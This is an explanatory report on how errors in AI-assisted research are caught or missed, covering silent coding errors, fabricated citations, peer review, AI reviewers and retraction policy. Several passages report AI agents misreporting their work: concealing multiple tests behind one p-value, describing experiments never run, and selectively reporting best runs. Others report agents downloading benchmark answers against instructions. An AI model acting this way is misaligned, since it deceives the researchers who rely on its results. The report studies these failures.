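# Where errors in AI-assisted research get caught, and how late

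## How a research result is checked and how missed errors are counted

Scientists rely on checks, steps at which a person or a program could notice an error, to keep mistakes out of the research record. Authors reread their own work, colleagues comment on it, journals send it to outside experts for peer review, and after publication other groups may rerun the analysis or repeat the study. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have handed a growing part of their work to AI models, mostly large language models (LLMs), which generate text and code. An agent is an LLM that can also run tools and carry out many steps with little supervision. AI-assisted research is research in which a model did part of the searching, coding, analysis, proving or writing. A model-amplified error is a mistake that a model introduced, repeated across a piece of work, or made look correct.

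### One dropped year, from author to replication

Suppose a researcher asks a model to compare rainfall with crop yields over thirty years. The model writes code that merges the rainfall and yield tables by year using an inner join, which keeps only the years that appear in both. One table labels 2012 as "2012*" because of a footnote, so the merged table omits that year. The program prints no error message, the chart looks normal, and the average is slightly wrong.

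In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent losing a year of data in an inner join that ran without an error. They call such mistakes silent errors, and they counted them in DS-STAR, an agent system for data analysis, on 1,054 test tasks. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 (38% of all tasks) gave a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure. The system ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest current models, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often a researcher using a stronger model would encounter silent errors.

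The author is best placed to find the mistake, having the raw data, the code, the intermediate tables and the whole exchange with the model. Counting rows before and after the join would be enough, but the author has to do it. The astrophysicist Paul Sutter describes failing to check in Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026). Coding agents had rewritten the core of his program for finding voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies, and had mishandled the edges of the sky survey, which spoiled everything computed afterwards. He worked on it for weeks without doubting it. He now thinks a couple of hours of testing would have caught the error.

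Publishing relies on researchers having read their own results first. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that when agents produce more than their owner can read, this first reading is missing and no number of later reviews replaces it.

Co-authors and colleagues usually see a draft, a few figures or a talk. They can ask for the code but often don't. Their strength is knowing what the answer should look like, which is how a collaborator spotted Sutter's problem ten minutes into his presentation. The dropped year would be much harder for them to notice, since the clue might be a sample size of 29 where they expected 30.

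Many authors then post a preprint, a version made public before peer review. Moderators at preprint servers screen for scope, plagiarism and submissions that are plainly not research. They work from the submitted file and do not judge whether the result is right, so a wrong but plausible average passes the screening.

Editors and reviewers read the manuscript and its supplement. They may have a link to the code, but they are not normally expected to run it. A bug got past them in a June 2025 *Nature* paper on "atmospheric thirst", the pull of the air on water in soil, rivers and lakes. The paper's code did not parse dates properly when selecting subsets of the data. According to Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026), the two reviewers raised several criticisms, but none related to the faults that later led to its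 retraction. The researchers found the bug themselves and called it a coding error, and nobody has tied it to AI. They say the corrected percentage will be only slightly lower. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan wants journals to rerun authors' data and code before accepting a paper. He said this after a different research team found inconsistencies in the dataset it had published for a study in *Science*.

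Reviewers sometimes miss obvious mistakes. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, collected 500 published articles and conference papers with telltale chatbot phrases, such as a mention of the writer's "last knowledge update". About a fifth came from major publishers. The collection includes only papers that were published with these phrases, so it cannot be used to estimate how often editors and reviewers stop such text.

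Readers see the published paper and whatever data and code the authors chose to share. Some know the subject better than the reviewers did, but none has a duty to check, and they pay most attention to surprising claims. When the physicist Till Sawala heard of a *Nature* paper that would have upended cosmology, he immediately suspected a mistake, and a preprint disputing the paper appeared about two weeks later, according to Scientific American's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake*. Readers don't react that way to a slightly wrong average. The atmospheric-thirst paper had collected 337 citations by the time *Nature* withdrew it.

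Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. Here, anyone who reruns the original script will drop the same year and get the published number, so the reproduction will succeed despite the error. To find the error, someone must read the code or write new code that starts from the raw tables. Replication, which repeats the study with new data, may give a different answer, but the difference could come from the dropped year, from chance or from a real difference between the samples, and the replication alone is not enough to tell which.

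### The errors that AI use introduces

The dropped year is a coding error. Researchers made all of the following mistakes before they had language models, with the partial exception of the first, which used to be rare:

- Fabricated references are citations to works that do not exist. An audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, which Retraction Watch summarised, found them in about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026.
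- Faulty code often runs perfectly well. Yan and colleagues describe a merge of two five-row rankings with no rule for pairing the rows, which produced a tidy table of 25. Another of their examples is a filter on "United States" where the data say "USA".
- Wrongly extracted or labelled data arise when a model reads papers or patient records into a spreadsheet and puts a number in the wrong column, or marks a patient as a healthy control.
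- Leakage means that test data find their way into the training data. Researchers then score a predictive model on cases it was built from, and its accuracy looks better than it is.
- Selective reporting means showing the analysis that worked and leaving out the others. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, had the model Claude analyse simulated noise, and it reported a correlation with p = 0.019. Only when he questioned the result did it disclose about 25 tests. Multiplying the p-value by 25, a standard correction, gives 0.475, which is no evidence of anything. With 25 independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.
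- Overstated summaries claim more than the results support. At the extreme they describe experiments that nobody ran.
- Flawed proofs contain a step that does not follow. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts within a day of posting them in October 2026, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

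Several of these can't be seen in a finished paper but are obvious in the files behind it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers to real scientific work and gave an AI judge the code and logs along with the text. A paper had to pass every item to pass, and the judge failed 114 of them on integrity, most often because the text described work that was never done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. That figure depends heavily on the judge and on the agent. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge, twice as many of them passed as before. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed on 11 of its 15 papers, though the same model was also the judge.

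Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numerical claims by hand to find where the bad numbers came from. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such errors are hard to catch even for someone with full access to the files. A program that only searched the files for each number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed ones.

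### How much research now involves AI

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs by December 2025. The estimate uses 379 words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts that month, compared with the 33% predicted by the trend from before ChatGPT. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, at least a quarter of all abstracts (0.17 ÷ 0.67) must have been edited this way, and combining many words raises the estimate. The method assumes that people have not picked up the vocabulary themselves.

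The estimate also measures wording, which does not cause errors like a dropped year. In passages of equal length, it was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. For analysis, there are only usage figures. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) cites a sample of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, 42% of which involved data analysis and modelling. It also cites OpenAI figures for June and July 2026, in which reading and writing made up most of the research requests to ChatGPT. None of these figures measures how many published results rely on code that a model wrote.

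### Detection rate, precision and lag

The detection rate of a check, also called recall, is the share of the errors present that the check finds. Precision is the share of the problems it reports that are real errors, and a reported problem that is not an error is a false alarm. If a paper has ten errors and a reviewer reports five problems, three of them real, the detection rate is 30%, the precision is 60%, and there are two false alarms. A reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every error in the text but have very low precision.

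False alarms take time to check. A widely shared post in November 2026 announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reported the assessment of a computational astrophysicist who had looked at a few of them. The first on the list was a statement that simulations match observations, which he thought was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. A few examples can't establish what share of the 872 are real errors, but they do make the count unusable until someone has checked the list.

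A check that fails to confirm something is just as easy to misread. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number when it can trace it to the right run. Human annotators agreed with the program on 78 of 85 certified numbers, a precision of 92%. But the program certified only 23% of the numbers it examined, and the annotators could trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. Treating "not certified" as "wrong" would therefore raise more false alarms than true ones.

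Detection lag is the time between an error entering the work and someone identifying it. Correction lag is the time between publication and a formal correction or retraction, which is a journal's withdrawal of the paper. Sutter's detection lag was a few weeks, and he had no correction lag because a colleague caught the error before publication. The atmospheric-thirst paper had a correction lag of about fifteen months, from June 2025 to 2 September 2026, although *Nature* had attached a public warning in May 2026. Retraction Watch reports that an editorial with fake references in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* was retracted about six months after publication. AI use in that case is suspected but not proven. Averages of either lag make the system look somewhat better than it is because they leave out errors that nobody has found yet.

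### How many errors survive several checks

If each check finds errors independently of the others, the share that survives all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses:

surviving share = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

where d₁ is the detection rate of the first check, d₂ that of the second, and so on. Take three reviewers who each find 30% of the errors, a rate in the range that trials with human reviewers have measured. The surviving share is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If all three find the same errors, the second and third add nothing and 70% survive. In the lucky case where no two of them find the same error, only 10% survive.

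Real reviewers probably miss more than 34% of errors because some errors, like the dropped year, are in places none of them check. Suppose half the errors in a paper are visible in the text and half are in code that no reviewer opens. If each reviewer finds 60% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, each still finds 30% overall. After three reviewers have worked separately, about 6% of the visible errors (0.4³) and all of the hidden ones remain, which is 53% of the total. Adding more reviewers who read only the text would barely reduce that share, but having one person read the code might.

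AI reviewers trained on similar data also tend to make similar mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If each reviewer caught 30% of errors, nine independent reviewers would together miss 4% and two would miss 49%. This comparison only indicates how much the independence assumption can matter, because the panel was not looking for errors in papers.

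### Counting errors that nobody found

The detection rate is hard to calculate. To say that reviewers found 30% of the errors, someone must know how many there were, but there is no record of the errors that passed every check. A review that finds no errors does not help, because it is equally consistent with a sound paper and a careless reviewer. Researchers have three ways around this problem.

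An experimenter can plant known errors in a manuscript, give it to reviewers and count how many they report. This gives a true detection rate for the planted errors, but those may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The result can depend on which errors are planted and what the checker gets to see. In one test that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, automated verifiers with access to execution logs caught nearly all the planted execution failures, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code.

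Researchers can count missed errors by auditing something that anyone can look up or recompute, such as whether a cited article exists. They can also check whether a reported mean is possible. If ten people give whole-number answers, the mean must be a multiple of 0.1, so it cannot be 3.47. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. Run on roughly 250,000 p-values, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers examined. Such audits can cover a whole literature with little effort, but they count only the kind of error they look for. Statcheck would miss a year dropped from the data, because the numbers computed from the shortened table would still be consistent with each other.

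Researchers can also check a result by redoing the analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) asked teams with different amounts of AI assistance to reproduce the numbers in published social-science articles, in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. Redoing an analysis can expose errors that nobody thought to look for, including errors in code. But it is slow, so samples of checked papers stay small, and it needs data that authors do not always share. When the new number differs from the old one, someone still has to work out which is wrong.

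## Four views on where errors should be caught

Most people who write about errors in AI-assisted research want more checking, but they disagree about whether to rely most on authors' own checks, peer review or scrutiny after publication. Some doubt that AI has created a problem that calls for new checks. Few people support only one kind of check. Maxim Topaz, for example, wants publishers to verify references before peer review and to screen the papers they have already published. Much of the debate is about fabricated references, which anyone can check, but many of the arguments also apply to code, data and proofs.

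### Before submission

Topaz, who develops AI applications for healthcare at Columbia University's School of Nursing, nearly published a fabricated reference. He routinely used AI tools to polish the grammar and formatting of his papers, and one tool inserted a nonexistent source. The journal asked him about it a few weeks after he submitted the paper. In Bove's *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (2026), he recalls being embarrassed, as an AI researcher who knew about hallucinations (plausible falsehoods that models generate), and wondering how often they fooled everyone else. That question led to his team's audit of biomedical references. He still uses the tools, and thinks the remedy is to "build verification into the workflow".

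One reason to check early is that errors spread. Clinical trials cite earlier studies, systematic reviews pool the trials, guidelines cite the reviews, and doctors follow the guidelines. An author can delete a fake study from a draft in a minute, but once the paper is out, someone has to find everything that relied on it. Even a correction may come too late. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined fabricated citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One of the citations had already appeared in a preprint by other researchers, who had corrected it in later versions. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the false reference from the first version and repeated it.

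Authors also have the most to work with, as the example of the dropped year showed. Ward (2026), in *Proofreader*, argues that they have the strongest motive too, because reviewers have too many papers and too little time to check each proof closely. Ward built a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code that tries to refute an author's proofs and searches for counterexamples. A separate agent then defends the proof and another arbitrates, which should stop some false alarms from reaching the author. For experimental work, *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes an agent that rebuilds and reruns some of a manuscript's experiments, chosen by the importance of the claim and the computing budget. This can expose results that don't reproduce, which nobody could detect from the text.

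In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) make the same case, arguing that AI has sped up the production of results but not their verification. A referee can need days to check a dense proof line by line, and submissions to three flagship AI conferences rose from about 45,000 in 2025 to an estimated 74,000 in 2026. Their tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing on the harder ones, and has agents check each section with access to the whole paper. A final agent merges the reports and searches the web to weed out false claims. Google gave the tool only to authors, before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, and many of those who answered a survey found it helpful. Under this arrangement, authors stay fully responsible for the paper, while referees keep control of the decision and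 receive papers with fewer errors.

All these tools depend on authors choosing to use them. Ansari proposes that conferences instead check every citation when a paper is submitted, as they already do for plagiarism. Authors would get a report and a chance to fix mistakes before review, and reviewers would look more closely at any paper whose citations could not be verified. The software would have to confirm that the cited work exists, that its authors, title, venue and date are correct, and that any link or identifier leads to it. Checking only that the link works would not be enough, because many of the fabricated citations had working links to unrelated papers.

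Topaz wants much the same from journals. He told the Indian news site ThePrint that it is unreasonable to expect reviewers to verify every reference, and that the obstacle to automatic checks is institutional. His team's method relies mainly on a yes-or-no lookup in four databases covering more than 250 million works. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the team also wants indexing services to attach integrity information to each paper's record, so that people who later use the paper can judge how reliable its references are.

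Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks such lookups miss the larger problem. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he calls fabricated references "low-hanging fruit" and worries more about inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations to real papers, which nobody can yet detect well. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, says in the same article that academics are under pressure to publish quickly. That pressure weakens the motive Ward relies on, since the authors most likely to make mistakes in a hurry are also the least likely to check their work. Jayaram and colleagues warn that, under their own proposal, an author who uses AI to remove the obvious faults may submit a paper that looks stronger than it is, making it harder for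 reviewers to tell it from a good one.

### At peer review

A careless author can skip a voluntary check, but every paper in a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to go through review. The organisers of AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a large AI conference, therefore want to strengthen review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size. Growth at that rate means recruiting less experienced reviewers and giving them more papers and less time.

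An AI reviewer, by contrast, costs little and does not tire. In less than a day, a system built on a frontier model reviewed all 22,977 AAAI-26 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. The organisers labelled its reviews as AI-written, left out scores and recommendations, and did not replace any human reviewers with it.

They argue for having both because people and models overlook different things. In a survey after the pilot, committee members were more likely to agree than disagree that the AI had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. If the members are right, pairing people with an AI is worth more than adding another human reviewer who shares the blind spots of the first two.

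Supporters can add that reviewers already use AI, with or without permission. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate by the detection company Pangram that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, in full and against its rules. When reviewers hide their use of a model, authors can't tell whose criticism they are answering, and a reviewer may defend a false point to avoid admitting where it came from. A labelled AI review from a system the organisers have tested at least avoids this concealment.

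Human review is also a modest standard to measure AI against. Jayaram and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which the NeurIPS organisers sent a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. These figures measure disagreement over decisions, and two committees can disagree about a paper's importance without either having missed an error. Jayaram and colleagues cite the experiment when discussing the largest role they can imagine for AI, which is to automate peer review completely. In a more limited arrangement, models would write some or all of the reviews and a human would still decide. They expect such changes to come gradually, as the models improve, and think human editors will become more important in safeguarding rigour.

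Respondents to the AAAI survey objected that an AI review could mislead the people making decisions, that authors might learn to write for the model's preferences to the detriment of the science, and that reviewers who rely on it might lose their skill. Many objected on principle, because they see peer review as an exchange of effort and trust between researchers. Even a better model working from the submitted PDF, as the AAAI system did, could not detect a year dropped in code that the authors never submitted, and neither could a human reviewer.

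Sheldon Jacobson is more cautious and wants experiments before journals adopt AI peer review. The article, *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed* (Jacobson, 2025), responded to an IOP Publishing poll of just under 350 physicists, in which 41% were positive about AI in peer review and 37% were negative. It appeared in September 2025, while the AAAI review process was under way.

### After publication

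Only a handful of people read a paper during peer review, but once it is published anyone can, including the few who know exactly what is wrong with it. The researcher Malički told MDedge, a medical news service, that publication "widens the circle of scrutiny" and that nobody should treat a published paper as the final word. Malički encourages readers to post their doubts on PubPeer, a website for public comments on papers, because a journal may decline to print a critical letter.

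Guillaume Cabanac, a French computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found an incorrect citation of his own work in a dentistry journal. A reviewer would have been very unlikely to notice the error, because a dentist would have had little reason to doubt the citation, but Cabanac saw at once that something was wrong. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Google Scholar notified him of the citation and he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the citation named *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. He reported it on PubPeer in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March.

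Others search more systematically. Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience in Berlin, writes scripts that sample references from the public database Crossref and look for details that don't match. He has checked and reported more than 500 papers on PubPeer. To find errors in the analysis itself, people outside the original team can rerun the code or repeat the study, as the teams organised by Brodeur and colleagues did with published social science. Reviewers with deadlines rarely have time to do this. Waiting until publication also lets people focus on checking results that others want to build on.

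Penalties are meant to reduce errors even in papers that nobody else checks, by giving authors a reason to check their references before a reader might. According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, the preprint server arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for unchecked model output. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that authors cannot resubmit a paper to her journal after she finds a fabricated citation in it.

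In May 2026 an ethics journal retracted a high school student's article about bias in healthcare algorithms. Retraction Watch reports that the student had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references before submission. The year before, another ethics journal retracted a paper on whistleblowing after a reader noticed fabricated references.

The weak point comes after someone finds an error. PubPeer alerts the authors to a comment, but Malički noted that no "police department" makes them or the journal respond. At the time of the biomedical audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers with fabricated references. Some journals also make stealth corrections, changing papers after publication without a notice, so readers of the earlier version aren't told.

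### The dispute over retraction

People who want penalties disagree about how severe they should be. Howard Bauchner, a former editor of *JAMA*, and Frederick Rivara, a former editor of *JAMA Pediatrics*, take the strictest position. In a commentary published with the Topaz audit in *The Lancet*, they argue that journals should retract any paper containing a fabricated reference. They write that anyone who agrees to be an author takes responsibility for the whole paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. They regard a fabricated reference in a published paper as consistent with research misconduct. Their rule is easy to apply because an editor only has to establish that the cited work does not exist.

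David Resnik, who works on research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on the citation's role in supporting the results. Topaz agrees. In one paper he audited, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated, and he would retract a paper whose conclusions rest on such references. He thinks a public correction is more proportionate when one or two are incidental to the findings. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 91% contained only one or two fabricated references, so the strict rule would require roughly 2,560 retractions in that group alone. Topaz would correct many of those papers because he thinks many of the authors made honest mistakes.

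Resnik and Hosseini (2026) had worked out the reasoning two months earlier, in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. They had once believed that a fabricated citation was never misconduct, but changed their minds. US federal policy defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. An institution must also show that the person departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Inventing a citation does not usually invent data, because most citations give credit or background, but it can in a review article or a study of publication patterns, where the cited papers are the data.

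Resnik and Hosseini give the example of a review that finds a drug side effect in five articles out of 100. If none of the five exists, the reviewer has fabricated the finding. The reviewer need not have intended it, because it is reckless to use a model known to invent citations and not check its output. Resnik and Hosseini answer two objections. The first is that they are stretching a definition written before language models existed. They reply that they are applying its existing rationale to a new technology. The second is that universities would be overwhelmed with allegations. They reply that only citations serving as data would qualify, and that they are not proposing a search through the old literature. They want institutions to set penalties in proportion to the nature, degree and frequency of the offence.

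Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that institutions rule on misconduct, and that misconduct involves intent. A journal can correct or retract a paper without deciding whether misconduct occurred. Hosseini holds that the journal owes readers a public correction even when the false citation had no effect on the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

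Much of the dispute is over what a fabricated reference indicates about the rest of the paper. If it means that the authors did not read their own manuscript, its role in the argument hardly matters, because the data may be no better checked than the references. If a program garbled one entry while formatting a list, the data are unaffected. Chris Graf, the research-integrity director at Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors could document the cause, such as a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper was reliable. In those cases, the publisher corrects the paper. More often, he said, such references reflect broader problems with the content. Cabanac compares a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". He wants publishers to warn readers promptly and then decide between correction and retraction.

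### No special problem

In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and fabricated citations, announced that it had found such citations in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. Goldman (2026) printed the NeurIPS board's reply in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. The board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for instance, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted reference. Establishing what the errors implied would take significantly more work.

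The board had told reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, and it promised to keep developing the review process. But it declined to treat a wrong reference as evidence of a wrong result, and that position is the main argument against special measures. Brett Duane, a co-author of the dentistry paper that miscited Cabanac, similarly told Naddaf and Quill that a corrupted citation suggested by a language model had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the paper's conclusions.

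Errors in references were also common long before ChatGPT. Resnik and Hosseini, who do not share this relaxed view, cite a meta-analysis which found that almost 17% of quotations in medical publications were inaccurate. Roughly half of these, or about one quotation in twelve, had major errors, such as citing a source that did not support the claim at all. The Topaz audit found about one fabricated reference in every 22,000 that it could check. The two rates measure different faults, and the audit covers years in which few authors used AI, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that inaccurate quotation has long been a worse problem in science than fabricated references. Coding errors also existed before language models.

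Models are also getting better at avoiding and finding errors. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge industry reports that some tools hallucinate less since companies added validation steps. Jayaram and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single prompt, found more than half of the errors in a set of mathematics and computer science papers that needed correction or retraction. A year earlier, the best model in the original test had found about a fifth, though under a stricter marking rule. On this reasoning, a journal that builds an elaborate procedure around the mistakes models made in 2025 may soon be checking for mistakes they no longer make.

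Ansari argues that a fabricated reference is harmful because, unlike one with a misspelt name, it has no real paper for readers to find. It appears to offer support that does not exist, sends later researchers looking for it, and may credit real people with work they did not do. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, likewise treat every reference as an implicit assertion that the source exists and supports the claim. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that references matter especially in AI research because its results are hard to reproduce, so readers need to trace them to something they can test. GPTZero has a commercial interest in the question because ICLR has hired it to check submissions.

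The share of biomedical papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, even as models improved. Wider use of models can outweigh a lower error rate. Topaz also points out that better models won't remove the fabricated references already in print.

### The disputed questions

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much an author should suffer for an honest mistake. The rest depends on facts that researchers can measure:

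- How many of their own errors do authors and their colleagues catch before submission? Early checking works best if authors find mistakes once they have the means and a reason to look. Topaz had the expertise and still needed the journal to tell him.
- How many errors do human reviewers find, and how many more does an AI reviewer add? The AAAI organisers' case depends on the two missing different errors. It also depends on precision. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a one-in-ten chance of including a critical error. Someone would have to sift about 100 reported problems to find one that matters.
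- How long do errors last in published papers, and how many people rely on them in the meantime? Relying on readers is reasonable if they find serious errors within weeks and journals act on what they find. It is much harder to defend if corrections take years or never come.
- What does redoing the work reveal that reading the paper does not? Besides uncovering errors, reruns and replications can show how often an error changes the conclusion, which is what the NeurIPS board said nobody had yet established for its papers.
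- What do early checks cost, including the hours that authors and editors spend on false alarms, and how does that compare with the cost of repairing the record later? A check that costs a dollar to run can still be expensive if it produces a long list of doubtful problems for every paper, most of which had nothing seriously wrong with them.

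## What authors and colleagues catch before submission

Researchers rarely record the mistakes they fix in a draft, so it is hard to say what share of their own errors they catch. Some studies measure how often models make mistakes during an analysis. Others give people material with known errors and count how many they notice. In those experiments, most people missed most of the errors, often even when they had all the information needed to find them.

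### Errors that arise during the analysis

Social scientists often have to label large amounts of text before they can analyse it. To test whether Conservative manifestos are further right on the economy than Labour ones, for example, they must first label thousands of sentences as left-wing or right-wing. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a language model does the labelling. They collected 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels and used 18 models, with several prompts, to label the same texts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and again with a model's labels. If the two results differed in statistical significance or direction, they counted the model-based conclusion as wrong.

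The best model, GPT-4o, produced a significant difference in 26.3% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. Baumann and colleagues give the two situations equal weight:

risk of a wrong conclusion = (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) ÷ 2 ≈ 31%

The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, slightly below the 53% for random labels. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models probably do better, although the gains from larger models were already shrinking in this study. The count is also strict, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even though they are nearly equivalent as evidence. Errors were most common near the threshold but remained common far from it.

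Mostly accurate labels can still lead to a wrong conclusion if the mistakes fall mainly on one side of a comparison. Suppose a Labour and a Conservative manifesto each have 1,000 sentences, half of them right-wing. A model labels every Labour sentence correctly but marks 100 left-wing Conservative sentences as right-wing. It is 95% accurate, but it labels 60% of the Conservative sentences right-wing and 50% of the Labour ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 tries. An author who spot-checked 20 labels would find about one mistake and probably conclude that the model was doing well.

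Careful prompting hardly helped, but a determined researcher could often produce a false finding by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. A co-author who saw only the final combination would have no reason to object.

Labelling some of the text by hand did help. Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a small human-labelled sample. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false positives was around 10%. Combining the human labels with the model's, without any correction, left it above 30%, because thousands of biased labels make a wrong estimate look precise, while a small random sample is noisy but not biased. Statistical corrections that use the human labels to estimate the model's bias brought false positives down to about the usual 5%,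 but they could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels alone cut the overall risk to about 20%, which on average beat every method that involved a model.

Many authors have had little encouragement to validate labels produced by language models. Of the 85 papers in the team's literature review that recommended labelling with these models, 48 did not discuss how to validate the labels.

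Kosmos, a research system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad question, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had scientists check 102 statements from three of these reports by redoing the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the system's code or the papers it cited. The scientists judged 79% of the statements accurate. The figure was 85% for those based on data analysis and 82% for those about the literature, but only 58% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. There were few interpretive statements (the percentages imply that 11 of 19 were accurate), and the company chose the reports. The pattern is still plausible, because a conclusion can go too far even when the calculation behind it is correct.

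One of Kosmos's showcase results draws a conclusion that its data can't support. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice and concluded that the animals were recycling certain molecules rather than making new ones. The data showed only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, which can't establish how it was produced. Rerunning the code would not expose the problem, but a biologist reading the report might well notice it. The biologist could not read everything behind the report, however, because an average run executes 42,000 lines of code.

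In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents called a hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way, or made the reverse error, in fewer than 1% of analyses. An AI auditor with the full transcript of each analysis did not catch these errors consistently. The researchers fixed them with a short program that compared the sign of each estimate with the predicted direction.

Selective reporting is harder to fix afterwards. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the effect of this selection.

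Some agents have also downloaded the answers to their own tests. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research agent and compared it with others at predicting how mutations affect proteins. They had to exclude Kosmos because it had downloaded the benchmark's labels from the internet, and then found that their own agent had downloaded test data too, despite instructions not to. They went back to a copy of the project saved before the download, blocked that route to the data and reran the later work. They could catch and fix the problem this early because the system had saved every step.

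### What the finished paper leaves out

Authors have those saved steps, which readers usually lack. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much difference this makes. They looked for four flaws in two open-source systems that run machine-learning experiments and write them up, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. To be sure that neither system had seen the task before, they invented one: classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

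A researcher can make a method look good by choosing easy benchmarks, the standard datasets on which methods compete. Luo and colleagues offered AI research systems 20 datasets and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 drew 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it could not. The resulting paper can describe its four datasets accurately without mentioning the other 16, so a reader cannot tell that the choice was careless or convenient.

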